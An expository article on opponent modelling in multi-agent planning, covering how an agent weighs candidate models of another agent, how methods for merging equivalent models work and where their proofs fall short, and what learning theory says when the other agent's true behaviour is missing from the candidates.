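# Opponent modelling when the other agent's true behaviour is not among the models considered

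## How an agent plans with a set of candidate models

Opponent modelling is the study of how one decision-maker can predict another's behaviour and use the prediction to choose its own actions. The name comes from early work on competitive games such as chess, but researchers also use it when the other party is a teammate, a student using tutoring software or the driver of a nearby vehicle. Older chess programs mostly used minimax instead, which chooses moves on the assumption that the opponent plays perfectly. Real players have habits and limits, and a program that models these can get better results than minimax.

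*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines a model as a function that takes some part of the interaction history and returns a prediction, often of the other agent's next action. A program can learn such a function from scratch by counting what the other agent does in each situation, but that may take more observations than the program will ever get. A quicker approach starts from a list of complete behaviours and uses observations to weigh them against each other. Each behaviour on the list is a candidate model, the list is the model space, and the agent that does the weighing and planning is the subject agent.

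*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) treats each candidate model as a black box that takes the history and returns a probability for each possible action. The candidates may come from a domain expert, recorded data or a program that generates them from the task description. None of these sources guarantees that the other agent's true behaviour, the rule it actually follows, is among the candidates.

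### Belief and best response in a small game

Take repeated rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, uses an example with three candidates, each of which throws at random with fixed odds. Call them A, B and C. The subject agent starts with equal belief in each, and the opponent throws Rock. Bayes' rule multiplies the belief in each candidate by the probability which that candidate gave to the observed action, then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

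new belief in m = (old belief in m × probability of the action under m) ÷ (the same product, summed over all candidates)

| Candidate | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Belief at the start | After one Rock | After two Rocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.658 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.237 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.105 |

The subject agent now needs a best response, the plan with the highest expected reward against its prediction. After one Rock, the weighted average of the candidates gives Rock 0.38, Paper 0.36 and Scissors 0.26. Paper beats Rock and loses to Scissors, so it earns 0.38 − 0.26 = 0.12 on average. Scissors earns −0.02 and Rock −0.10, so Paper is the best response. The agent can use the average here because a strategy's expected payoff against a spread of possible opponents equals its payoff against their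 mean.

These candidates don't depend on past rounds, but others can. For example, a candidate could model the opponent as always throwing whatever would have won the previous round. The subject agent's throws then influence the opponent's later throws, so the agent has to plan ahead. The procedure that Albrecht and colleagues analyse expands a tree of possible futures, weights each branch by the current belief, and updates the belief along the way. It therefore assigns extra value to an action that would reveal which candidate is right, but this is justified only if one of them is right.

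### The tiger problem

In rock-paper-scissors, every player sees every throw. Much of the work on candidate models concerns harder settings, where the subject agent directly sees neither the state of the world nor the other agent's actions. The standard example is the tiger problem, in which an agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. The agent gains 10 points for opening the prize door, loses 100 for opening the tiger's door, and loses 1 for listening. When it listens, it hears a growl from the tiger's side 85% of the time.

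With one step left, opening a door is worth the risk only if the agent is at least 90% sure the door is safe (10 × 0.9 − 100 × 0.1 = −1, the same as listening). One growl makes an undecided agent 85% sure, which is not enough. Two growls from the same side make it 97% sure.

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) adds a second agent facing the same doors. If either agent opens a door, the tiger's position is random at the next step, so earlier growls no longer help locate it. An agent that listens also gets a signal, with 90% accuracy, of what the other agent did: a creak from the left or right if the other agent opened that door, or silence if it listened. The other agent can affect the subject agent's payoff only by moving the tiger.

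Their framework extends the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of a single agent that acts on a hidden state and receives noisy observations of it. In an interactive POMDP, the hidden state includes both the position of the tiger and a candidate model of the other agent. Some candidates are very simple, such as one that makes every action equally likely. "Intentional" candidates describe an agent that has its own beliefs and preferences and acts optimally on them. Those beliefs may in turn concern the subject agent, and this nesting could continue forever, so in practice it stops at a chosen level. A level-0 agent treats all other agents as noise, a level-1 agent considers level-0 candidates, and so on.

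In one example update, the subject agent knows that the other agent starts undecided between the doors. It solves the decision problem for that candidate model, which predicts that the other agent will listen, hear a growl and become 85% confident that the tiger is on one side. The subject agent cannot know which side. It then hears a growl from the left and no other sound. It assigns a probability of 0.85 to the tiger being on the left and, after working through the combinations, about 0.745 to the other agent also leaning left.

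Tracking the models this way lets an agent make more confident predictions. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi calculate an example in a three-step game where the subject agent starts out not knowing what the other believes. With two steps left, it can predict with probability 0.966 that the other will listen, whereas an agent that treats the other as constant noise keeps that probability at 0.8.

An interactive dynamic influence diagram (I-DID) represents the same problem as a graph, with separate nodes for uncertain quantities, decisions and rewards. *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Zeng and Doshi, 2014) describes a special node, the model node, which contains the candidate models. The solution method works from the bottom up. It solves each candidate, enters the resulting action probabilities into the subject agent's diagram, and solves that diagram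 as an ordinary single-agent problem.

### Policy trees

Solving a candidate model produces a policy tree, which gives an action for every sequence of observations up to a fixed horizon. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Diversifying Agent's Behaviors in Interactive Decision Models*, describe it as a set of alternating actions and observations, with actions at the nodes and observations on the branches. The tree below is for an undecided agent that plays the tiger problem alone for three steps.

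| Step | What the agent has heard | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet | Listen |
| 2 | One growl, from either side | Listen |
| 3 | Two growls from the left | Open the right door |
| 3 | Two growls from the right | Open the left door |
| 3 | One growl from each side | Listen |

Written out in full, this tree has seven nodes, with one at the first step, two at the second and four at the third. With three actions available at each node, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible trees. If the agent also distinguishes creaks, it has six possible observations (either of two growls, combined with a left creak, a right creak or silence), its tree has 43 nodes, and the number of possible trees is about 3 × 10²⁰. These counts are for a toy problem with three steps, and they leave out agents that randomise. The model space cannot hold every conceivable behaviour, so someone has to choose which to include.

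### Why the model space explodes

Even a modest initial list of candidates becomes unmanageable, because each candidate's beliefs change over time. A candidate's new belief after each step depends on the action it took and the observation it received, and each resulting belief counts as a new candidate. The subject agent did not see what the other agent observed, so it must keep all the possibilities. Zeng and Doshi show that |M| candidates can grow to as many as |M| × |A| × |Ω| at the next step, where |A| is the number of the other agent's actions and |Ω| is the number of its observations. *Team Behavior in Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (2014) gives the same bound and illustrates an update in which two candidates become four.

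In the tiger problem the bound multiplies the list by 3 × 6 = 18 at every step. It allows for candidates that are indifferent between all three actions. A candidate with a single best action branches only on its observations, which means a factor of six, or of two if it hears growls and no creaks. Starting from ten candidates:

| Updates so far | Upper bound (×18) | One best action, growls and creaks (×6) | One best action, growls only (×2) |
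|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 180 | 60 | 20 |
| 2 | 3,240 | 360 | 40 |
| 3 | 58,320 | 2,160 | 80 |

Nesting models inside one another further increases the computation. If each level holds at most M models, solving a problem with l levels requires solving on the order of Mˡ single-agent problems.

Many of these candidates are redundant, however. For example, a listener who hears a sound from the left and then one from the right ends up as undecided as one who hears them in the opposite order. Planners can go further and merge candidates that prescribe the same behaviour (behavioural equivalence) or that give the subject agent's optimal plan the same expected value (value equivalence). Merging shortens the list but does not add any behaviour that was missing from it.

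### When no candidate is right

Misspecification means that no candidate model predicts the true behaviour. Pan and colleagues, who call it "modelling insufficiency", wrote in 2022 that most I-DID research still assumed that the model node contained the true behaviour. Theorists have a related requirement, that the prior contain a "grain of truth".

The agent's belief usually doesn't show whether any of the candidate models is good. Its probabilities always sum to one, so they only rank the candidates against each other. Albrecht and Stone count this among the weaknesses of the method. The lack of a good candidate does become visible if the other agent takes an action to which every candidate gave probability zero, because Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero.

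A true behaviour can fall outside the model space in at least four ways, which cause different kinds of harm. The simplest is a fixed behaviour that nobody included. Ganzfried's example sets candidates A, B and C against an opponent who throws Rock 80% of the time and the other two 10% each. The subject agent's prediction is always a weighted average of its candidates, none of which throws Rock more than half the time, so its predicted chance of Rock never exceeds 50%, however long the game lasts. Its belief settles on A. A wrong model does harm only when it leads to a wrong plan, and here the plan is right because Paper is the best response to both A and the real opponent. The subject agent expects 0.3 points a round and earns 0.7.

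Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026), in *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*, tested several methods in a small poker game and a negotiation game. They measured regret, the expected reward that the learner loses by responding to its model instead of to the real opponent. Their baseline was a learner that assumes the opponent acts uniformly at random. When some mixture of the candidates could reproduce the opponent's strategy, a method that estimates the mixture cut regret to below 1% of the baseline's. The methods that relied on candidates did no better than the baseline when no mixture could reproduce the strategy. A method without candidates cut regret to between 2% and 6% of the baseline's, but it needed a hundred observed plays for each of the opponent's decision points.

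The other agent may also fail to optimise as assumed. In an interactive POMDP, an intentional candidate gives zero probability to any action that is not optimal for it. Suppose the subject agent's only candidate follows the three-step tree above. Both agents listen at the first step, and the subject agent hears a growl from the left. At the second step it listens again and hears a creak and another growl from the left. The candidate never opens a door at this step, so by Bayes' rule the subject agent attributes the creak to noise. After two growls it is 97% sure that the tiger is on the left, and it opens the right door, expecting 6.7 points. If the other agent did open a door by mistake, the tiger moved and the first growl no longer indicates where it is. The correct probability is then 85%, and opening the door loses 6.5 points on average. People do make such mistakes, and Albrecht and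 colleagues cite evidence that people do not meet strict assumptions of rationality.

The other agent's behaviour may also change over time. This is misspecification only if no candidate changes in the same way, since a candidate can depend on the whole history and may itself learn. Albrecht and colleagues describe an agent that switches at random between two behaviours, one that always chooses a first action and one that always chooses a second. Both behaviours are candidates, but once the agent has used both actions, each candidate assigns zero probability to an action that occurred, and Bayes' rule leaves the belief undefined. Adding the probabilities of observed actions instead of multiplying them fixes this example but fails in others. If the agent always chooses the first action and the candidates are "always first" and "either, at even odds", the additive rule settles on two thirds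 and one third when it should become certain of "always first". If several agents learn at once, the history no longer comes from any stable set of behaviours, a difficulty that *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls "policy drift".

The most dangerous opponent adapts to exploit the modeller. A second example of Ganzfried's can be extended slightly to show how. The candidates throw Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). An opponent who throws all three equally often is the exact average of these candidates, yet the modeller's belief converges on (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), which fits such play slightly better than the others. The best response to that candidate is Scissors. Scissors is harmless against a uniformly random opponent, since every throw earns zero on average.

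But suppose the opponent knows how the subject agent learns. It throws each option 33 times, in random order, and then switches to Rock. By then the subject agent gives the only candidate that favours Rock a probability of about one in 200 million. Each new Rock triples that candidate's odds, but the subject agent still plays Scissors and loses seventeen rounds in a row before it changes to Paper. The opponent can then switch again.

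Deeper nesting helps against some opponents of this kind, because the subject agent can include candidate models in which the opponent also models it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi concede that an agent with any finite number of levels may still fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. Removing the limit does not solve the problem, because an agent that was optimal against everyone would have to model the other agent's model of it, and this self-reference leads to impossibility results similar to Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

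## Proofs about merging candidate models

Two candidate models can contain different beliefs and still predict the same behaviour. In the tiger problem with one step left, an agent that puts the chance of the tiger being on the left at 2% opens the left door, and so does one that puts it at 6%. *Exact solutions of interactive POMDPs using behavioral equivalence* (Rathnasabapathy, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2006) uses this fact to shrink the model space. An agent can hold infinitely many beliefs, but for any fixed horizon there are only finitely many policy trees, so the candidates fall into finitely many classes. *Approximate Model Equivalence for Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Chandrasekaran, 2010) works through the one-step case, where the 90% threshold for opening a door leaves three classes.

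Two candidates m and m′ are behaviourally equivalent if OPT(m) = OPT(m′), where OPT(m) is the solution of m's decision problem, usually a policy tree. Pynadath and Marsella, in *Minimal Mental Models* (2007), give a version for any agent with beliefs, actions and a utility function. Their procedure solves the candidates one at a time and keeps each only if its policy differs from that of every candidate already kept.

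### The minimal set

Zeng and Doshi define the behaviourally minimal set as the largest selection of candidates in which no two are behaviourally equivalent. It holds one representative of each class. Any member can serve as the representative, so the set is not unique, but its size is fixed. The representative takes over the probability of the candidates it replaces:

new belief in the representative, given state s = sum of the old beliefs in all members of its class, given s

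Here is an example with five candidates and one step left.

| Candidate's belief that the tiger is on the left | Its action | Subject agent's belief in the candidate | Belief in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Open left | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.06 | Open left | 0.20 | (same class) |
| 0.30 | Listen | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | Listen | 0.30 | (same class) |
| 0.95 | Open right | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The planner computes this sum separately for each position of the tiger. Both agents listen to the same tiger, so if it is on the left, the other agent is more likely to believe it is there.

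Zeng and Doshi prove that replacing the full set with the minimal set leaves the subject agent's solution unchanged. The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With one step left, the value of an action a is

Σ b(s, m) × R(s, a, aₘ), summed over all states s and candidates m,

where b is the subject agent's belief, R is its reward and aₘ is the action that candidate m predicts. All members of a class predict the same action, so they all have the same R, which can move outside the sum over the class. What remains inside is the total belief in the class, and that is exactly the belief which the representative received. The value of every action therefore stays the same.

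Now suppose the result holds with n steps left, for every belief. With n + 1 steps left, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected value of the subject agent's next belief. The one-step argument covers the immediate reward. The chance of each observation depends on the state and on both agents' actions, so it is the same for all members of a class. Members also share a whole policy tree, so after any observation they follow the same branch and remain equivalent. The next belief is therefore a merged version of the one the agent would have held without merging, and the n-step result applies to it.

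Planners can also merge candidates that become equivalent later. Zeng and Doshi's example has three candidates, which assign probabilities of 1%, 5% and 50% to the tiger being on the left. With two possible growls, an ordinary update would produce six new candidates, but their method produces three. A growl from the left moves the 1% candidate to about 5%, and a growl from the right moves the 50% candidate to 15%. With two steps left, both updated candidates predict that the agent will listen, then open the left door only if the next growl comes from the right. The planner therefore generates just one of them and adds the other's probability to it.

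### What the proof takes for granted

The minimal set is a subset of the starting set. The proof compares the plans made with the two sets, but does not compare either plan with the best plan against the real agent. If the true behaviour was missing from the starting set, merging leaves the same mistaken plan in place.

Exact merging also leaves learning unchanged. Behaviourally equivalent candidates give the same probability to every action, so each observation multiplies their weights by the same number. It makes no difference whether the planner adds the weights before or after the multiplication. For example, take candidates A, B and C from the rock-paper-scissors game above, and add an exact copy of A, with belief 0.25 in each of the four. After one Rock, the belief in A and in its copy is 0.333 each. If the planner merges them first, A starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.667, which is the same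 total. (Deleting the copy and sharing its weight equally would be a mistake, as it would leave A at only 0.5.)

It follows that exact behavioural merging neither creates nor cures misspecification. If every candidate gave an action probability zero, so does every representative.

Zeng and Doshi also assume that the candidates differ only in their beliefs, and that the subject agent knows the other agent's "frame", meaning its available actions, sensors and payoffs. They write that merging still applies when the frame is uncertain, because it compares solutions instead of descriptions, though the dependencies in the diagram change. This works for candidates that differ in payoffs, but those that differ in sensors need more care. Suppose one candidate hears growls with 85% accuracy and another with 80%. Both follow the three-step tree shown earlier, because two growls from the same side make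 even the less accurate listener 94% sure. But the chance of hearing two matching growls, and so of opening a door at the third step, is 74.5% for the first candidate and 68% for the second. Merging the candidates based on the tree alone would lose this difference.

A further condition is that the other agent affects the subject agent's reward only through its actions. Pynadath and Marsella point out that this condition can fail. A teacher may prefer pupils who like her to pupils who fear her, even if both groups obey completely. Merging the models of the two groups would discard a difference she cares about.

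### Saving the cost of solving every candidate

To find the exact classes, the planner has to solve every candidate and compare the trees. Zeng and Doshi show that this takes up to (|Ω|ᵀ⁻¹)² × |M|² comparisons for |M| candidates, |Ω| observations and T steps. For ten candidates in the three-step tiger problem with six observations, that is up to 129,600 comparisons.

They therefore propose an approximation. The planner solves a random selection of candidates, and any other candidate whose belief lies within a distance ε of a solved one simply inherits its solution. If the planner solves the lower-level models exactly, the error from one such substitution is at most

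(highest reward − lowest reward) × T × ε.

This limits how much the other agent would lose by following the inherited plan, but the subject agent may lose a different amount by predicting it. For example, two candidates in a one-step tiger problem might put the chance of the tiger being on the left at 9% and 11%. Their beliefs are 0.04 apart, because the chances of left and right each differ by 0.02. The 9% candidate opens the left door and the 11% candidate listens. If the 11% candidate inherits the other's solution, it loses 1.1 points by its own estimate, well within the limit of 4.4. But the subject agent now predicts that this candidate will open the door, when it would actually have listened. Zeng and Doshi acknowledge that the effect on the subject agent's plan is hard to determine. They also found no useful limit for cases where the planner solves the lower-level models approximately,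 since a small change in one agent's predicted behaviour can completely change the other's best plan.

In *Utilizing Partial Policies for Identifying Equivalence of Behavioral Models*, Zeng, Doshi and colleagues (2011) instead compare only the upper part of each policy tree and measure the distance between the candidates' beliefs at the points where the comparison stops.

### Merging candidates that agree for one step

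Action equivalence is a looser relation. Two candidates are actionally equivalent at a given step if they predict the same action, or the same probabilities over actions, at that step, even if they behave differently later. However many candidates there are, the number of classes cannot exceed the number of actions, which is three in the tiger problem.

The difficulty comes at the next step, when members of one class may move to different classes. The planner has to give each class probabilities for moving to each new class. Zeng and Doshi, in *Speeding Up Exact Solutions of Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams Using Action Equivalence* (2009), base these on how the planner's belief is divided among the members. If the planner gives a class's two members probabilities of 0.35 and 0.30, and they move to different classes after some observation, the class splits in the proportions 0.54 and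 0.46. Zeng and Doshi offered a proof that this preserves the predicted probabilities of the other agent's actions at every step, and concluded that the method was exact.

In their later paper, Zeng and Doshi claim only that the merge is exact if one set of probabilities is correct for every physical state, and they note that often no such set exists. In the tiger problem, for example, suppose the other agent started undecided and has heard one growl. One candidate believes the tiger is probably on the left, and the other believes it is probably on the right. Both will listen at the second step, so the planner merges them. If the other agent then hears a growl from the left, the first candidate opens the right door and the second listens again. The correct probability that the merged class moves to "open right" after this growl is therefore 0.85 if the tiger is on the left, but 0.15 if it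 is on the right.

The planner can enter only one number, so it uses the average, 0.5. It then predicts a 50% chance that the other agent will open a door at the third step, when the correct figure is 74.5%. The 2009 proof does not account for this error because one of its steps treats the other agent's next observation as independent of which candidate is right, although both depend on where the tiger is.

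Averaging can also produce behaviour that no candidate would show. In one example from the later paper, the merged diagram allows the other agent to open the right door, listen once and then open a door again, which none of the original candidates allowed.

### Candidates that look the same under one plan

A planner can compare candidates by what the subject agent would see rather than by what the other agent does. Chandrasekaran calls two candidates subjectively equivalent if they give the same probability to every sequence of actions and observations that the subject agent may go through. Behaviourally equivalent candidates are always subjectively equivalent, and so are candidates that differ only in situations that the subject agent's plan never brings about.

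Candidates that predict the same behaviour under the subject agent's current plan may predict different behaviour as soon as that plan changes. For example, the subject agent might play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player cooperates or defects. Each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. One candidate model of the other player always cooperates, while a second cooperates until the subject agent defects and then defects in every remaining round.

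As long as the subject agent plans to cooperate throughout, the two candidates behave identically, and the agent earns 30 points against either. If it merges them, keeps "always cooperate" and plans again, its best response is to defect in every round, for an expected 50 points. Against the retaliating opponent, it gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, or 14 in total. It could have earned 32 by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last.

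Chandrasekaran's algorithm avoids this problem by assuming that the subject agent chooses each of its actions equally often. Using the agent's real plan would require solving the problem that merging is meant to simplify. Under this assumption, every sequence that any plan could lead to has a nonzero probability, so the algorithm can distinguish the two candidates in the prisoner's dilemma.

The approximate version merges two candidates if their sets of probabilities differ by at most ε, measured by a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions. Two candidates that are each within ε of a third can be more than ε apart. The algorithm therefore picks a representative at random, merges every candidate within ε of it, and repeats with the candidates that remain. Different random picks can give different classes.

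Chandrasekaran derives a limit on the resulting error in the subject agent's expected reward, of (highest reward − lowest reward) × T × 2ε. This limit applies only if the planner merges models at the first step alone and solves the lower-level models exactly. The derivation also misapplies Pinsker's inequality, which limits the difference between the distributions to the square root of 2ε, not to 2ε. When ε is small, correcting this makes the limit much larger. In the three-step tiger problem with ε = 0.001, it rises from 0.66 points to 14.8.

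### Merging by what a mistake would cost

Pynadath and Marsella's utility equivalence starts from the subject agent's own reward. Suppose the list already contains candidate m′ and the planner is considering whether to add m. It calculates two numbers, both on the assumption that m is the correct model:

- u(right), the subject agent's expected reward if it plans for m
- u(wrong), its expected reward if it plans for m′ by mistake

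If u(right) − u(wrong) is zero or less, the mistake causes no loss and the planner leaves m out. The approximate version also leaves m out if the loss is below a chosen threshold.

They illustrate this with a simulated school bully, who must predict how a teacher will punish him and a classmate who laughs along. The bully starts with 66 candidate models of the teacher, which differ in how much she cares about each pupil. Behavioural equivalence reduces these to four or five, depending on what the bully wants. Utility equivalence leaves between two and four. For instance, if two models differ only in whether the teacher punishes the classmate, and the classmate laughs regardless, the bully loses nothing by treating them as one. Seven of the 66 types of bully need only one model of the teacher if they accept a 10% loss. One type still needs four models when it accepts a 25% loss, and dropping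 any of them could reduce its expected reward by up to half.

The test works in one direction only, so the order of the candidates matters. Suppose there are two candidate models in rock-paper-scissors: A, against which Paper is the best response, and a uniform thrower, which plays all three options equally often. If A is already on the list, the planner can leave out the uniform thrower, because Paper does as well against it as any other throw. If the uniform thrower comes first, every throw is a best response to it, and the planner may settle on Scissors. Scissors loses an average of 0.2 points a round against A, where Paper would win 0.3, so the planner adds A and keeps both models. Pynadath and Marsella state that removing any model from the finished list would leave the subject agent worse off, but in this case the agent could remove the uniform thrower without losing any points.

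More seriously, the test considers one candidate at a time, while the subject agent usually plans against a mixture. Candidate A and the earlier opponent who throws Rock 80% of the time share a best response, Paper, so mistaking either for the other does not reduce the payoff. But suppose the subject agent assigns probability one half to A and one half to a candidate that always throws Paper. Its best response is then Scissors, which earns 0.40 a round. If the planner has replaced A with the 80% Rock player, the best response appears to be Paper, which in fact earns 0.15. The replacement also assigns different probabilities to each throw, so the subject agent's beliefs will develop differently from then on. Behavioural merging avoids both the wrong best response and the change in beliefs.

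### Merging by value, and a game of matching pennies

Conroy, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *A Value Equivalence Approach for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, do take the rest of the list into account. They remove both candidates from the list, put one back, and calculate the expected value of the subject agent's optimal plan, then repeat this with the other. If the two values are equal, the candidates are value equivalent, and the planner keeps only one and gives it their combined probability. In the approximate version, the values may differ by up to ε.

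Merging candidate models can be harmless. In one of the paper's examples, an unmanned aircraft has to intercept another before it reaches a base, and the same interception plan works against the different routes the intruder can take. In its tiger example, the paper presents two candidates with different policy trees as exactly value equivalent, but the printed values for the separate paths add up to about 1.31 for one and 1.37 for the other. The pair is therefore only approximately equivalent, with an ε of about 0.06.

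Problems arise when two candidate models are equally profitable but require different plans. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows one side of a coin, and the subject agent wins 1 point if the coins match and loses 1 if they do not. Its two candidate models of the opponent are "always heads" and "always tails".

| Subject agent's plan | Opponent always shows heads | Opponent always shows tails |
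|---|---|---|
| Show heads (best against "always heads") | +1 | −1 |
| Show tails (best against "always tails") | −1 | +1 |

The optimal plan has a value of +1 whether the list contains only "always heads" or only "always tails". The two candidates therefore satisfy the exact definition, and the planner may discard "always tails". The subject agent then shows heads and scores −1 against an opponent who always shows tails. The original list included the opponent's true behaviour, so the planner caused the misspecification by merging the candidates.

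Whether the definition merges "always heads" and "always tails" depends on the other candidates on the list, not on how much the agent would lose by confusing the two. Suppose half the belief is on a third candidate that tosses a fair coin. The value of a single round is then 0.5 whether the other half is on "always heads" or "always tails", so the two still count as equivalent. If the third candidate instead shows heads 75% of the time, the value is 0.75 with "always heads" and 0.25 with "always tails", so the definition keeps them separate.

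Conroy and colleagues also conclude that replacing a candidate with one that is value equivalent to within ε changes the expected value of the subject agent's plan by at most ε. This follows from the definition when comparing a list that contains one of the two candidates with a list that contains the other in its place, but not when comparing the merged list with the original, which contained both. In matching pennies, for example, a subject agent that assigns probability one half to each candidate expects 0 points from a single round before the merge and 1 point after it, even though ε is zero.

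Under either reading, the bound applies to the reward that the subject agent plans for, which can be very different from the reward it receives. In a ten-round game with both candidates, the agent expects 0 points from the first round and, after seeing the opponent's coin, 1 point from each of the other nine. With "always heads" alone, it expects 10 points. If the opponent always shows tails and the subject agent keeps to its plan, it scores −10. Bayes' rule cannot correct the mistake, because the only remaining candidate gave the first tails a probability of zero.

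Pynadath and Marsella's test rejects this merge. When the opponent always shows tails, the right plan earns +1 and the plan made for "always heads" earns −1, a loss of 2 points. The test compares two plans against the same opponent, so both numbers come from the same column of the table. Value equivalence compares what each plan earns against the opponent it was made for, so it uses the +1 in the top left and the +1 in the bottom right and ignores the −1.

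Computing value equivalence is also a practical problem, because the planner would first have to solve the full problem with all the candidates, which merging was meant to make unnecessary. Conroy and colleagues call this a seeming paradox. They avoid it by estimating the values from recorded games, multiplying the frequency of each sequence of play by the reward it brought. A follow-up by Conroy, Zeng and Tang, *Approximating Value Equivalence in Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams Using Behavioral Coverage*, proposes an approximate way to compute the relation for candidate models.

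When the test uses recorded games, the result depends on how the subject agent was playing at the time. Conroy and colleagues argue that, with enough data, the recorded policy approaches the optimal one. But if the subject agent had played matching pennies by tossing a fair coin, it would have averaged zero against every opponent, and the test would treat all possible opponents as equivalent and keep just one.

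## Proofs about learning when the true behaviour is excluded

Merging models can remove the true behaviour from the model space, and often the space never included it. The subject agent still observes the other agent's actions, so learning from those actions might make up for a poor set of candidate models. Game theorists and statisticians have proved many results about when it does.

### When Bayesian learning leads to correct predictions

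Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who repeat the same game forever, see each other's actions and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They proved that if each player's beliefs are compatible with the strategies the others actually use, each player eventually predicts future play accurately. If the players also maximise their expected payoffs, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

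The simplest way to be compatible is to have a grain of truth, meaning that the prior gives the true behaviour positive probability, however small. The probability that the agent assigns to any sequence of actions is a weighted sum over its candidates, so it is at least the prior weight of the true behaviour times the probability of the sequence under that behaviour. Bad predictions push the assigned probability towards this lower bound, so they cannot continue indefinitely.

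Suppose, for example, that the opponent in matching pennies always shows heads, and the subject agent gives this candidate a prior probability of one in a million. The probability the agent assigns to the whole sequence can then never fall below one in a million, because this candidate alone contributes that much. Each round in which the agent gives heads a probability of one half or less at least halves the sequence's probability, and twenty such rounds would take it below one in a million. There can therefore be at most nineteen, whatever other candidates the agent considers.

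Kalai and Lehrer's general condition, absolute continuity, is weaker than a grain of truth. It requires every event that has positive probability under the true behaviour to have positive probability under the agent's belief as well. For example, if the true behaviour is "always heads", the agent's only candidate might decide the first round by a coin toss and show heads in every later round. That candidate gives an endless run of heads a probability of one half, so the belief satisfies absolute continuity even though the true behaviour is not on the list.

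The condition also covers events that depend on the whole infinite course of play. Suppose the agent believes that the opponent shows heads with some fixed chance, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely, and the true chance is 0.6. The long-run share of heads will be exactly 0.6, but the agent gives that exact value a probability of zero, so absolute continuity fails. The agent's predictions still approach 0.6, so the condition is not necessary for learning, although it is sufficient. Sandroni and Werlang (1995) point out in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* that absolute continuity is innocuous in a finitely repeated game, where it only ensures that players can apply Bayes' rule. It is a much stronger requirement in an infinitely repeated game.

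Even a grain of truth guarantees accurate predictions only of what actually happens, not of what would happen if the agent acted differently. Take the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, but with no last round. A patient agent gives 99% probability to an opponent who retaliates forever after one defection and 1% to an opponent who always cooperates, so it never risks defecting. If the opponent is the unconditional cooperator, the agent predicts every move correctly but earns 3 points a round when it could have had 5. The true behaviour is among the models considered, but the agent never collects the evidence that would identify it. Albrecht and colleagues found in experiments that prior beliefs can significantly affect long-term payoffs, and that the size of the effect depends on how far ahead the agent plans.

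### Why a grain of truth is hard to come by

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Achieving Equilibrium in Interactive POMDPs*, extended the convergence result to settings with hidden information, like the tiger problem. If the agents' initial beliefs are compatible with the truth, their behaviour converges to a subjective equilibrium, in which each agent's plan is optimal given its beliefs and its observations never contradict those beliefs. The agent may still be wrong about situations that do not arise. But they found this convergence difficult to demonstrate by computation, because suitable initial beliefs are hard to find.

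The nesting of models is one reason the true behaviour may be excluded. When two level-1 agents meet, each considers only candidate models that treat everyone else as noise. Neither agent treats the other as noise, so each may act in a way that is missing from the other's candidates. The same problem arises when both agents are level 2.

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) proved that in many repeated games, if players optimise against sufficiently diverse beliefs, each chooses a strategy that its opponent was certain it would not use. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) illustrates this with two players who each believe that the other shows heads with a fixed but unknown chance. Each would learn the other's chance if it were fixed. But a player who optimises against such a belief shows one side for certain in almost every round, and switches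 sides as the belief shifts. Neither player has a fixed chance of showing heads, so both beliefs are wrong. Nachbar remarks that it is as if each player were certain that it was more sophisticated than the other.

The 2003 theorem states that, in a large class of games, the players' lists cannot meet all three of these conditions:

- Learnability: if the opponent used any strategy on a player's list, that player's predictions would become accurate.
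- Consistency: each player has a best response, or something arbitrarily close to one, on the opponent's list.
- Diversity: the lists include simple variants of their members. If one player's list contains a deterministic strategy, the other's contains a version with the actions relabelled, for instance with heads and tails swapped. For each randomised strategy, there is also a deterministic one that uses only actions which the original takes with at least some minimum probability.

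The proof is easiest to follow in matching pennies, where player 1 wins if the coins match. Suppose player 1 has a deterministic best response, s, and s is on player 2's list, as consistency requires. By diversity, player 1's list contains a strategy for player 2 that always shows the opposite of s, which Nachbar calls the "evil twin" of s. If player 2 used the evil twin, player 1 would learn to predict it, by learnability. Player 1 would then know that s loses nearly every round, while tossing a coin would break even. So s stops being optimal in a situation that player 1 considered possible, which means it cannot have been a best response.

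The theorem still holds when players randomise. An optimising player randomises only between actions that look equally good, so the deterministic variant that diversity requires to be on the list is also optimal, and the same argument rules it out. The theorem also covers players who optimise only approximately.

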